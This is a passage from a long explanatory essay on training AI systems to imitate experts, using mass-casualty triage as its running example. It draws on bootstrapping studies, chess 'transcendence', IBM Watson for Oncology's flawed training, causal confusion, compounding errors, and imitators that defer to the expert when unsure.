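Whether a model is more accurate than the expert it imitates can depend on the form of the inputs. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and models of their judgments 72%, which seemed to count against bootstrapping. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the new models were more accurate than the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly,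 more than the average officer or the average model.

### A chess player better than its teachers

Much larger systems can gain in the same way. For *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the next character in written records of human games from an online chess server, without giving them the rules. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The first two then played at a level of roughly 1450 to 1500. At that level, the first network should score more than 90% of the points against any player whose games it was trained on.

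The result depended on a setting called temperature, written τ, which controls how strongly a system favours its most probable choice. In the usual form, the system plays move *a* in position *s* with probability

P_τ(*a* | *s*) = P(*a* | *s*)^(1/τ) / Σ_b P(*b* | *s*)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the possible moves *b*. Suppose the network has learned that players choose three moves 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it plays them in those proportions. At 0.5, it plays the favourite about 66% of the time, and at 0.1, more than 99%.

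At a temperature of 1, the network in effect picks a teacher at random and copies its move, blunders included. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if all the teachers face the same positions equally often, such a mixture cannot do better on average than the best of them. At a temperature close to zero, the network acts like a majority vote. Suppose a hundred weak players face a position in which one move saves the queen. Forty find it, and the other sixty split evenly among twenty different mistakes. A system that always plays the most popular move will save the queen, even though any one player would probably lose it.

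With the temperature lowered almost to zero, the weakest-trained network chose the move a strong chess engine rated best in about 30% of positions, up from about 23%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, and by much more in a few critical positions. It was still an ordinary player, but it made fewer of the blunders that lose games between beginners.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, which fits this explanation.

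A copy of top experts may not surpass them, because top experts probably have the least noise to remove. In Goldberg's study, modelling improved accuracy about as much for the five best psychologists as for the others, but those five had accuracies below 0.4 and so still had plenty of room to improve. The premise requires only that the copy match the expert, so it can hold even if the copy does no better.

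Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors does not produce new ideas. For example, a system that always chose the most popular human move would not have played AlphaGo's Move 37.

### Three ways to surpass the teachers

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this work with two more ways an imitator can outdo every person it learned from. The researchers tested all three by inventing many facts about fictional people and places, creating simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and training language models on what the experts wrote.

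*Denoising* is the majority vote from the chess experiment. It requires experts who handle the same kinds of cases and make independent errors. In one test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts still answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one was the most common.

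*Selection* means taking each answer from whoever knows the subject. This works only if experts supply more of the training data in the areas where they are better. In simulations where experts wrote mainly about what they knew, a model trained on enough of them became almost perfect, even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. Hospital records may be weighted towards expertise in this way, since burns specialists see most of the serious burns. Records from a mass-casualty incident probably are not, because whoever arrives first has to handle every kind of case.

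*Generalisation* means combining what several experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country that town is in. This requires the experts' knowledge to share a common structure and the training data to include enough examples of such combinations. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy. It got more than 60% right when it could write out the intermediate step. A casualty with both burns and crush injuries might require this kind of combination, but generalisation had the weakest results of the three, and the test questions were about invented facts with clear answers.

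### Errors that experts share

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people's errors are rarely independent, because people often share misconceptions. A standard formula shows how much this limits averaging. If each expert's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, the average of *n* experts has an error variance of

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten experts reduces the variance to 37% of a single expert's. Averaging a million reduces it only to 30%, because averaging doesn't cancel the errors they share. Officers who learned triage from the same manual will share its mistakes. A vote among Semmelweis's colleagues would have rejected handwashing no matter how many voted.

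A copy of one person has the same limitation, since it removes her occasional lapses but keeps her consistent mistakes. To learn how judges make bail decisions, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict whom they would release. The results suggested that judges treat irrelevant details as meaningful. If a judge reacts to the same irrelevant detail every time, a faithful copy will too, and faulty training data can make the copy even worse.

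### Imitation or outcomes

If the trouble is that experts share mistakes, the obvious remedy is to train the system on what happened to the patients. In Goldberg's data, a formula that simply added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others, chosen because they matched the diagnoses, scored 0.44. That was better than any of the psychologists or any of their models, and close to the 0.46 of the best possible weighted sum. Dawes gives comparable results for other tasks, with the outcome-trained models tested on cases they had not seen:

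| What people predicted | People | Models of the people | Equal weights | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, as judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, as judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Models trained on outcomes beat models trained to imitate experts in every comparison. Models that weighted every cue equally beat both in the three comparisons about students, where the researchers had data on only about a hundred people. Dawes estimates that a model needs 15 or 20 cases for each cue before weights fitted to outcomes do better than equal ones. A large neural network has many more parameters to fit than a weighted sum, so it would normally need far more data.

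In a study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, noted a set of features and rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, so a copy of those ratings would have been useless for predicting survival. But the features they had noted did predict survival when a model weighted them based on how long patients had lived.

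Goldberg could find no reliable way to identify the best psychologist without the diagnoses. Neither agreement with the group nor consistency was a reliable guide. So an ambulance service needs outcomes to know whom to copy, and if it has outcomes, it could train the system on those instead. The best answer to this objection is probably that choosing an expert takes fewer outcomes than training a system. Once the service has found a good officer, she can judge thousands of recorded or simulated casualties whose outcomes nobody knows, and each judgement becomes a training example.

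#### When outcomes are missing or misleading

Sometimes there is no outcome to train on. Dawes gives the example of choosing graduate students for their eventual professional fulfilment, which nobody can define precisely and would take at least twenty years to observe. In triage, deaths are easy to count, but an officer may also be trying to save limbs or keep an ambulance free for the next explosion. Training on the officer's decisions would preserve these other aims, which training on deaths alone would drop, but it would also preserve her mistakes.

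Outcomes can also be known for only some of the cases. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime on bail only if a judge releases him. If judges used something missing from the records, such as how defendants behaved in court, the people they released will differ from the people they detained in ways the records don't show. The system's predictions about the detained people may then be badly wrong.

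Triage has a worse version of this problem, because treatment changes the outcome. Suppose officers send every casualty with a certain chest wound straight to surgery, and 2% die. They let casualties with a certain leg wound wait, and 4% die. A system trained to give priority to whoever is likeliest to die would put the leg wounds first, because their recorded death rate is higher. But the rate for chest wounds is low because the officers sent those casualties straight to surgery, not because the wounds are minor. A system trained to copy the officers would correctly put the chest wounds first, even without a model of why they are more urgent.

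Developers can combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes imitation as usually faster and cheaper than reinforcement learning. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns from imperfect demonstrators and then uses reward to surpass them. Its premise is that ordinary imitation assumes the expert's policy is the best available, which usually nobody has verified. For triage, the reinforcement learning stage would still need a reward that does not repeat the mistake about chest wounds.

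Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, points out that noisy, inconsistent decisions create something like an experiment. If officers sometimes send a certain kind of casualty first and sometimes make him wait, for no medical reason, the records begin to show what difference waiting makes. In Cowgill's model, an algorithm can remove human biases only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it preserves them or makes them worse. If an ambulance service used a perfectly consistent copy of one officer everywhere, its new records would contain almost no similar casualties who had received different treatment, and it would find it much harder to discover that the officer had been wrong.

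## Errors that come from poor training

The models that outperformed the experts they imitated were trained on good data. Goldberg's models, for instance, used the same scores from real patients that the psychologists saw, and every rating the psychologists made was recorded. Hospitals and ambulance services seldom keep such complete records. A model trained on poorer records can make much worse decisions than the expert it imitates, however good that expert is.

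Training can be poor in several ways. If too few experts supply the decisions, the AI learns their personal habits along with their skill. If the cases are unrepresentative or invented, the training doesn't establish how to treat the kinds of patients left out. If the records are old, the AI keeps recommending treatments that the experts have since given up. If the records omit something the expert saw, the AI learns to link the decision to some other detail that happened to accompany it. Sometimes the records contain something other than the expert's decision. For example, a hospital might log the colour of the band each casualty arrived in, when a second medic had already changed some of the triage officer's choices.

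### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had most of these faults. It was an early commercial attempt to bring the judgement of leading specialists to places with few or none, although the doctor still chose the treatment. In 2012 IBM arranged for doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train the program, and within a few years IBM was selling it in Asia.

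Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of an investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes a training session on bladder cancer. Three oncologists met with five IBM engineers to decide how the program should rank treatments: green for recommended, orange for an alternative, and red for not recommended. When they discussed patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such people, and the radiation specialist pointed out that not every decision had a trial to support it. They still had to choose colours. A colour could therefore reflect either extensive evidence or only the three doctors' inclinations, and the program was trained on their preferences without data on what had happened to their patients.

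The more serious criticisms came from inside IBM. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports on two presentations that Andrew Norden, the deputy health chief of IBM's Watson division, gave in June and July 2017. According to the documents, one or two doctors had trained the program for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" patients they had invented. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many the program needed. IBM executives were telling customers that the program's advice was based on data from real patients.

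A hundred cases is very few for a decision with dangerous exceptions. If one patient in a hundred has a condition that rules out the usual drug, even 106 representative cases have about a one in three chance of including no such patient. Invented cases may be worse, because people asked to make up a patient with ovarian cancer will probably think of a typical one.

One of Norden's examples was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug with a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came up while IBM was testing the system, and that no real patient had received it. The documents contain no reports of harm to patients. The case is still troubling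 because hospitals were already using the program, and it made a mistake that presumably none of the eminent specialists who trained it would have made.

The hospital also defended the invented cases. It said it had started with real patients' records in 2014, but that IBM had found invented ones more suitable. Standards of care change so fast that old records don't reflect the newest treatments, and invented cases can cover options that the hospital's own patients never received. This argument is reasonable, but it means that cases can be fully up to date only if they are partly imaginary. A researcher STAT consulted wanted evidence that the invented patients resembled real ones, which seems the right thing to ask for.

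Watson was also hard to update, even though its training cases were invented. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, told STAT that updating it had "been a struggle". A conference presentation had just changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week, but his team had to add new literature and new cases to change Watson. Today's language models are easier to update because a hospital can put the current guideline in the prompt.

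According to Norden's slides, the hospital's recommendations sometimes departed from national guidelines. Andrew Seidman, another of Watson's trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias", because it came from experience with a vast number of patients. His defence is essentially the case for copying top experts, and it may well be right for many patients. But with only one or two doctors for each cancer, no one can tell which departures reflect better judgement and which are just habits. Oncologists at a Danish hospital dropped Watson after finding that they agreed with it in only about 33% of cases. They thought it put too much weight on American studies.

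### Agreement with local doctors

As the Danish hospital did, most research on Watson measured the share of patients for whom the program and the local specialists chose the same treatment. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 59 studies of software that advises cancer teams, 26 of them about Watson. They report that Watson's rate of agreement with specialists ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. The top figure comes from a Chinese study in which Watson matched the specialists on 23 of 24 patients with ovarian cancer but only 5 of 42 with stomach cancer, a rate below the reported range.

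Doctors and Watson can disagree for several reasons. In South Korea, agreement on advanced colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after national insurance began to pay for newer biologic drugs, because doctors switched to them while Watson, which was out of date, still recommended the older chemotherapy. In a Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, agreement was only 27.5%, and about 40% of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended a class of drug that might have been excellent advice in New York but that China had not yet approved. Other patients refused a treatment they could not afford, or were too old or frail for it. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation* also quotes one of Watson's trainers in New York as saying that doctors sometimes realised the program had got a case right and they had got it wrong.

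High agreement is just as hard to interpret. A hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed Watson nearly 100% of the time, but nobody there had the expertise to disagree. The figure also depends on what counts as a match. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled detailed results for 1,738 patients. Specialists chose a treatment that Watson had marked as recommended for 55% of them and a treatment it had marked for consideration for another 29%, so agreement was either 55% or 84%. For almost 10%, they chose a treatment that Watson advised against. A hospital would most want to know about those 166 patients, but it can't tell from an agreement rate whether Watson or the specialists were right about them.

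A high rate of agreement with an excellent expert can hide a deadly fault. Suppose systems A and B each match her in 950 of 1,000 cases, so both score 95%. A differs from her in 50 cases where two treatments are almost equally good, and each time its choice lowers the patient's chance of survival by one percentage point. B differs in 50 cases where the patient has a condition that makes the usual drug dangerous, and each time its choice lowers the chance of survival by 30 points. A's disagreements cause an expected 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 additional deaths, while B's cause 50 × 0.30 = 15.

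Weighting each mismatch by the harm it would cause distinguishes the two systems only if the test includes enough dangerous cases. The median study in the review by Wu and colleagues had 175 patients. If a fatal combination of illness and drug occurs in one patient in a thousand, a study of that size has an 84% chance of including no such patients.

Some studies measured survival instead. In one study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. Severity of illness could explain this gap, because patients too ill for the recommended treatment receive something else and tend to die sooner. Wu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a study of colorectal cancer, in which advanced disease was linked to both lower agreement with Watson and shorter survival.

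### What the expert saw and the record left out

Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson sometimes recommended a type of chemotherapy that he would normally use only if it had. The program could not explain why. It might have learned something useful, or it might have relied on the wrong detail, which is a well-studied failure of imitation learning.

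A triage officer assesses 100 casualties with similar recorded pulse and breathing. Forty are pale and clammy, which she takes as a sign of internal bleeding, so she gives them red bands. She gives the other 60 yellow bands. The form has no box for pallor, but it has one for whether the casualty is under a blanket. Bystanders also noticed who looked ill, and they have covered 36 of the pale casualties and 6 of the others.

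Training favours anything that predicts the expert's choices, including whether a casualty is under a blanket. She gave red bands to 36 of the 42 casualties under blankets and yellow bands to 54 of the 58 without. A system that gives red to everyone under a blanket and yellow to everyone else therefore matches her in 90 of the 100 cases. If the engineers test it on other casualties from the same incidents, it will match her about 90% of the time again, so the test won't reveal that it relies on blankets.

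The next bombing happens on a freezing night, and the crews cover everybody with blankets. If the mix of casualties is the same, the copy gives all 100 a red band and agrees with the officer only 40% of the time. At a site with no blankets, it gives everyone yellow, and all 40 people who may be bleeding internally have to wait. If the form had not included a box for blankets, the copy would have given everyone yellow at both sites and matched the officer 60% of the time, so the extra information made it less accurate on the cold night.

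De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, drew attention to this counter-intuitive effect and found it in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which a person teaches a robot a task where only a cup matters, but the robot learns to locate the cup by looking at a bowl and so does the task correctly only until someone moves the bowl.

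More data of the same kind doesn't help. Recording a million casualties on the officer's form would only give a more precise estimate of the link between blankets and red bands. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) makes the general point that more data, memory and computing power will not solve every decision problem, because some require knowledge of what causes what.

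### What causal methods can repair

The remedy depends on what is missing. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish between information that only the expert saw and disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator saw. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the data omit. Ticket prices also depend on operating costs that the staff did not know when they set the margins.

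A triage officer may see that a casualty is pale, but the log doesn't record it. Disturbances can also distort the log. Suppose the radio fails for ten minutes and the ambulance crews never get her orders. The log then shows casualties she had ordered to hospital still waiting at the scene. Because the scene fills up in the meantime, an AI trained to imitate her might learn that she makes people wait when it is crowded. A good imitator would recover as much as possible of what she saw and ignore the effects of the radio failure.

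#### Information only the expert saw

Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, deal with doctors who respond to a patient's real condition while the copy gets only imperfect signs of it. Call the recorded situation *s*, the imperfect sign *w* and the hidden condition *u*. In the blanket example, these are the pulse and breathing, the blanket, and the pallor. An ordinary copy picks the action *a* with the highest value of

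Σᵤ P(*u* | *s*, *w*) · 1[the expert chooses *a* given *s* and *u*]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The trouble lies in P(*u* | *s*, *w*), because the link between the sign and the condition can change from place to place. Bo and Ghassami replace it with P(*u*), which is simply how common the condition is.

For a casualty under a blanket, the ordinary copy estimates the chance of pallor at 36 out of 42, or 86%, and chooses red. The repaired copy estimates it at 40% with or without a blanket and chooses yellow. Its decisions no longer change with the weather, but it leaves every pale casualty waiting. Bo and Ghassami acknowledge that a copy without access to the hidden condition cannot, in general, reproduce the expert's decisions. They also note that if nothing changes between training and use, relying on the imperfect sign usually helps, as it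 did when the copy scored 90%.

Researchers tested the method on hourly records from real intensive-care patients, hiding the level of lactate, a substance in the blood that reflects how well the blood is supplying the tissues. The records did not include the doctors' treatments, so the researchers wrote a rule to simulate the doctor. With this simulated expert, the method made fewer mistakes than ordinary behaviour cloning when they changed the mix of patients or the errors in the lactate measurements. The method relies on two assumptions that a hospital could not easily check: that the expert follows the same rule everywhere, and that both the imperfect sign and the patient's earlier recorded state carry enough information about the hidden condition.

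#### Disturbances the expert did not see

Shao and colleagues use the fact that many disturbances fade. A gust of wind affects a drone now but hardly matters a minute later. They look back to a time before the present disturbance began, predict from that earlier history what situation and action should follow, and fit the copy to those predictions. Written as a formula, the copy π has to satisfy

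E[*a*ₜ − π(*h*ₜ) | *h*ₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where *a*ₜ is the recorded action, *h*ₜ is the history up to now, and *h*ₜ₋ₖ is the history up to *k* steps ago. Averaged over all cases with the same earlier history, the copy's action must equal the recorded one. Because the copy works from the whole history, it can also pick up clues about what the expert knew.

In simulations of ticket pricing and of three walking or running robots, ordinary behaviour cloning failed to learn anything useful, while this method came closest to the expert. It did worse the longer the disturbances lasted. Engineers must also know how long disturbances last, or at least the maximum, and assume that each one adds something to the action. Shao and colleagues warn that the method does not suit every setting, especially healthcare, where hidden influences usually combine in more complicated ways. In *Confounded Causal Imitation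 Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) remove the first requirement by using statistical tests to find how far back to look, but they still assume that disturbances add to the action.

#### Knowing which cues to ignore

A third approach leaves out the misleading cues. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated robot that learns to cross a maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. During training, the compass tends to point east when the expert turns right, because the same gust causes both. A robot trained by ordinary imitation learns to turn right whenever the compass points east, and it walks into walls when the wind changes. Ordinary methods almost never reached the goal, while the methods that left out the misleading cues achieved about 90% of the expert's success rate on average.

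This works because the robot's position, joint angles and speed contain most of what it needs, so it can do without the compass, but the triage form has no substitute for pallor. The method also needs a diagram of what influences what, which the researchers had because they built the maze. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows how to determine exactly when such a diagram and the recorded demonstrations are enough for successful imitation, even though the expert and the copy see different things. But nobody has a complete diagram of a bombing. For the ambulance service, adding a box for pallor to the form, or a camera, would probably help more than any of these methods.

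### Tests for each fault

A hospital can look for each fault before it relies on a copy. To find out whether too few experts trained the copy, engineers can retrain it without one of them and count how many decisions change. If many do, its advice depends heavily on which experts took part. If only one doctor supplied the decisions, outside specialists will have to judge the same cases.

A hospital can detect unrepresentative training cases by comparing them with its own recent patients, then running the AI copy of the expert on every new patient for a few months without anyone acting on the results. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* similarly advises hospitals to ask for proof that a system works on their own data under realistic conditions, since a system trained at one hospital may fail at another that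 keeps its records differently. Rare dangers may not appear during those months, so testers should add invented cases, such as a bleeding patient for every drug that can cause bleeding.

Outdated practice is fairly easy to detect if someone plots agreement month by month, as the Korean figures suggest. A hospital could also write a few test cases for each guideline change and stop using the copy for the affected illness until it gets them right.

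The best test for missing information is to ask the expert to repeat her own decisions from the record alone. Suppose the triage officer makes the same choice 90% of the time when she watches a video of the casualty again, but only 70% of the time when she reads the form. Her ordinary inconsistency accounts for the 10% of choices she changes after watching the video. The further drop of 20 points comes from information missing from the form, which a copy trained on the form can only guess at from things like blankets. Many records will also have some entries left blank. In one series of studies that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers had to exclude 16.6% of cases because the information was incomplete, so testers should check what the copy does when an important entry is blank.

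Testers can catch a copy that relies on the wrong cue by changing one detail at a time. If adding a blanket changes the copy's answer from a yellow band to a red one, and the officer says the blanket should make no difference, they have found the fault. This follows the remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose, which is to intervene in the situation or ask the expert. The method works only if someone thinks to test the relevant detail.

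To find out whether the records are wrong, an observer has to follow the officer for a few shifts and compare what she ordered, and when, with what the log shows. The training data has to exclude anything that happened because of her decision. Otherwise, an AI trained to imitate her may learn to give red bands to people wearing oxygen masks, when the medics fitted the masks because she had chosen red.

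Finally, independent specialists should review the cases where the copy and the expert disagree and estimate the harm from each choice, without knowing which was the expert's. A hospital should not leave these tests to the company selling the copy. IBM, for example, had little incentive to commission such a demanding review. According to Norden's slides, the existing studies of agreement had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", and a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" with the product already on sale.

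## Unfamiliar situations and long chains of decisions

The third premise concerns incidents that have not happened yet, which the training data cannot include. Many of these will involve new cases of a familiar kind. A triage officer may never have seen a casualty with exactly this combination of a crushed leg and burnt hands, but she has sorted many people with crushed limbs or burns, and an AI trained on her decisions can draw on both. Engineers can estimate how often it will get such cases right by leaving some past incidents out of the training data and testing it on them.

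A new kind of case is harder. Suppose the next attack uses a nerve agent. The casualties have no wounds, some are convulsing, and medics who touch them without protection collapse too. Nothing in the officer's records resembles this, so a high score on past bombings is no evidence of what the copy will do. The copy will still give every casualty a triage colour. The officer may never have seen a nerve agent either, but she can recognise that she lacks the relevant experience and phone somebody who has it.

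A copy built on a large language model has at least read about nerve agents, probably more than the expert it imitates has, but it might not use what it has read. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe Napoleonic wargames they ran with language models. France invaded Russia in 1812 in every game, whatever had happened earlier. The models seemed to be reciting history instead of reasoning about the current position. Nobody yet knows what makes them switch from one to the other.

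Familiar cases can also go wrong if the decisions form a chain. Sorting casualties is mostly a series of single decisions. If the officer puts one casualty in the wrong triage band, that casualty suffers, but the mistake doesn't change the next casualty's injuries. Running the scene is a chain, because sending the only free ambulance to a hospital forty minutes away changes every decision the officer will face for the next hour and a half.

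### How small errors compound

Tests of an AI trained to imitate an expert normally measure its error rate, *e*, in situations the expert faced. Once the AI is in charge, its own decisions affect which situations it faces. If each mistake spoils only one decision, the expected number of wrong decisions out of *T* is *Te*.

In the worst case, the first mistake leads somewhere the expert never went, and the copy gets every later decision wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at the first decision is *e*, and it then costs *T*. The chance that it comes at the second is at most *e*, and it then costs *T* − 1. Adding up all the possibilities gives at most

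*e* × [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = *e* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2

This grows with the square of *T*. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) recount in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that Ross and Bagnell proved a looser limit of *T*²*e* in 2010.

Suppose a copy of an expert errs once in a thousand decisions, and an incident requires a hundred. On a scale where total failure is 100, the expected loss is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if one mistake does not lead to others. If it does, the expected loss can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. (The sum above gives about 5.) Testing the copy on the expert's records would not show which to expect, because it would agree with her 99.9% of the time in either case.

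The difference depends on how easily someone can correct a mistake. Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that lowers the limit to *Te* in settings where recovery is more or less possible. A second round of triage can correct a wrong band, but staff can do little about an ambulance that left twenty minutes ago with the wrong patient.

Imitating an excellent officer makes this problem worse in one respect. She seldom gets into trouble, so her records contain few examples of getting out of it. An average officer makes more mistakes but has had practice recovering from them.

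### Letting the copy make mistakes

The classic remedy is to train the copy on the situations its own decisions lead to. Engineers train a first version on the expert's records and let it act. They save the situations it reaches, including the bad ones, and ask the expert what she would do in each. Then they add her answers to the training data, train a new version and repeat. Ross and colleagues published the best-known form of this method, DAgger, in 2011.

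The expert's time may not be the main obstacle. According to Cohen and colleagues, the number of answers the method needs from the expert grows with the square of the number of decisions (*T*²). That suggests roughly 10,000 answers for a hundred decisions, or about 28 hours of work at ten seconds each, although the formula leaves out a constant that could make the total much higher.

The bigger problem is that the copy has to be in charge while it is still bad at the job. Training it this way at real scenes would kill people, because the officer explains what the copy should have done only after it has acted. If the officer makes the decisions and the copy only makes suggestions in the background, nobody dies from the copy's mistakes, but it never reaches the situations those mistakes would have led to.

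The method also assumes that engineers can start again from the same point as often as they like. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving system that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. Engineers can't restart a real bombing either. They can restart a simulator, but it teaches recovery only as well as it predicts what follows a bad decision. Even the officer's answers may be less reliable after a bad decision, because she has little experience of taking over a scene that someone else has ruined.

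### Colours and drip rates

Later theory makes compounding error look less serious for some decisions and more serious for others. The good news concerns discrete choices, where the expert picks from a short list such as red, yellow and green. It depends on the penalty used in training. With the log-loss, a copy that gave probability *p* to the expert's actual choice pays a penalty of −log *p*. That is about 0.1 if the copy thought her choice 90% likely, but 6.9 if it thought it 0.1% likely. Probabilities multiply along a chain and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the penalties for single steps add up to a penalty for the whole chain:

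−log [*P*(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *P*(*a*_T | *s*_T)] = Σₜ −log *P*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

A copy is therefore penalized heavily for treating the expert's choice as nearly impossible at one crucial step, even if it does well at the others. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that with this penalty, a longer chain may do no harm in some settings. This is encouraging for triage bands, but it assumes that the copy meets the same sort of incident it trained on, so it doesn't help with the nerve agent.

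An AI that imitates an expert can match a choice of colour exactly, but it will almost never exactly match a continuous choice, such as the rate of a drip or the angle of a steering wheel. It is therefore slightly off at every step. If each step magnified the error by 10%, an initial error of a thousandth of a unit would grow to nearly 14 units after a hundred steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially like this even when the system settles down by itself after a disturbance and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. Their proof uses two systems that need different corrections, with too few demonstrations to show which one the copy is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but the expert acted. A copy that tries to act as she did, using an equally smooth and simple rule, will make one of the two systems unstable, and its small errors will then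 compound. In a simulation of such a system, random inputs, or none at all, eventually did better than every imitator tested.

If the system does not settle down by itself, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in errors. These theorems are about worst cases. They show that such systems exist, but they don't establish whether a patient on a drip is one of them.

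*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two fairly simple remedies used in robotics. In the first, the copy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before looking again. This keeps it from reacting to its own small errors, and it works if the system being controlled settles down by itself. The second adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions while she demonstrates, so that the records show her recovering. This can also work in systems that don't settle down by themselves, as long as the expert can steady them. In tests on simulated running robots, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such repeated consultation is unnecessary in theory.

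Neither remedy transfers easily to an emergency. Acting for several steps without checking the patient is a poor idea when the patient might stop breathing, and no hospital would add random errors to real doses. But Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are varied enough. Records from several officers who handle similar scenes a little differently might provide some of that variety. An officer's own inconsistency, which makes her less accurate than a model trained to imitate her, could also help to train that model.

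### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues instead have the AI learn to imitate the expert on the job and hand a decision back to her when it is unsure what she would do. Their method never requires restarting the environment.

The copy begins with a list of hypotheses about how the expert decides, each with a weight. Whenever she makes a decision, hypotheses that gave it a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The copy takes a hypothesis seriously only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For each possible action, the copy then uses the lowest probability that any serious hypothesis *k* gives it, and it asks the expert with whatever probability is left over:

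*P*(copy chooses *a*) = minₖ *P*ₖ(*a*)

*P*(copy asks) = 1 − Σₐ minₖ *P*ₖ(*a*)

For example, two hypotheses might remain about how the officer would classify this casualty. One gives red a probability of 90% and yellow 10%, while the other gives red 60% and yellow 40%. The copy chooses each color with the lower of its two probabilities, so it chooses red 60% of the time, yellow 10% of the time, and asks her the other 30%. It would never ask if the hypotheses matched exactly, and would always ask if one gave red a probability of 100% and the other gave yellow 100%.

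Questions become rarer because each answer lowers the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it badly. Those hypotheses eventually drop out, and the remaining ones differ less. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubed probabilities of asking, summed over infinitely many steps, have a finite expected total. The copy may never stop asking altogether, but it has to ask less and less often.

This is attractive for the third premise because hypotheses that agree on every bombing will probably disagree on a nerve agent, and the copy will then ask. But it requires the list to include the expert's true way of deciding. If every hypothesis on the list is wrong in the same way, the copy will go ahead without asking. Cohen and colleagues accept that no computer model will match a real person exactly, but hope a close approximation would be enough.

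#### What the bound guarantees

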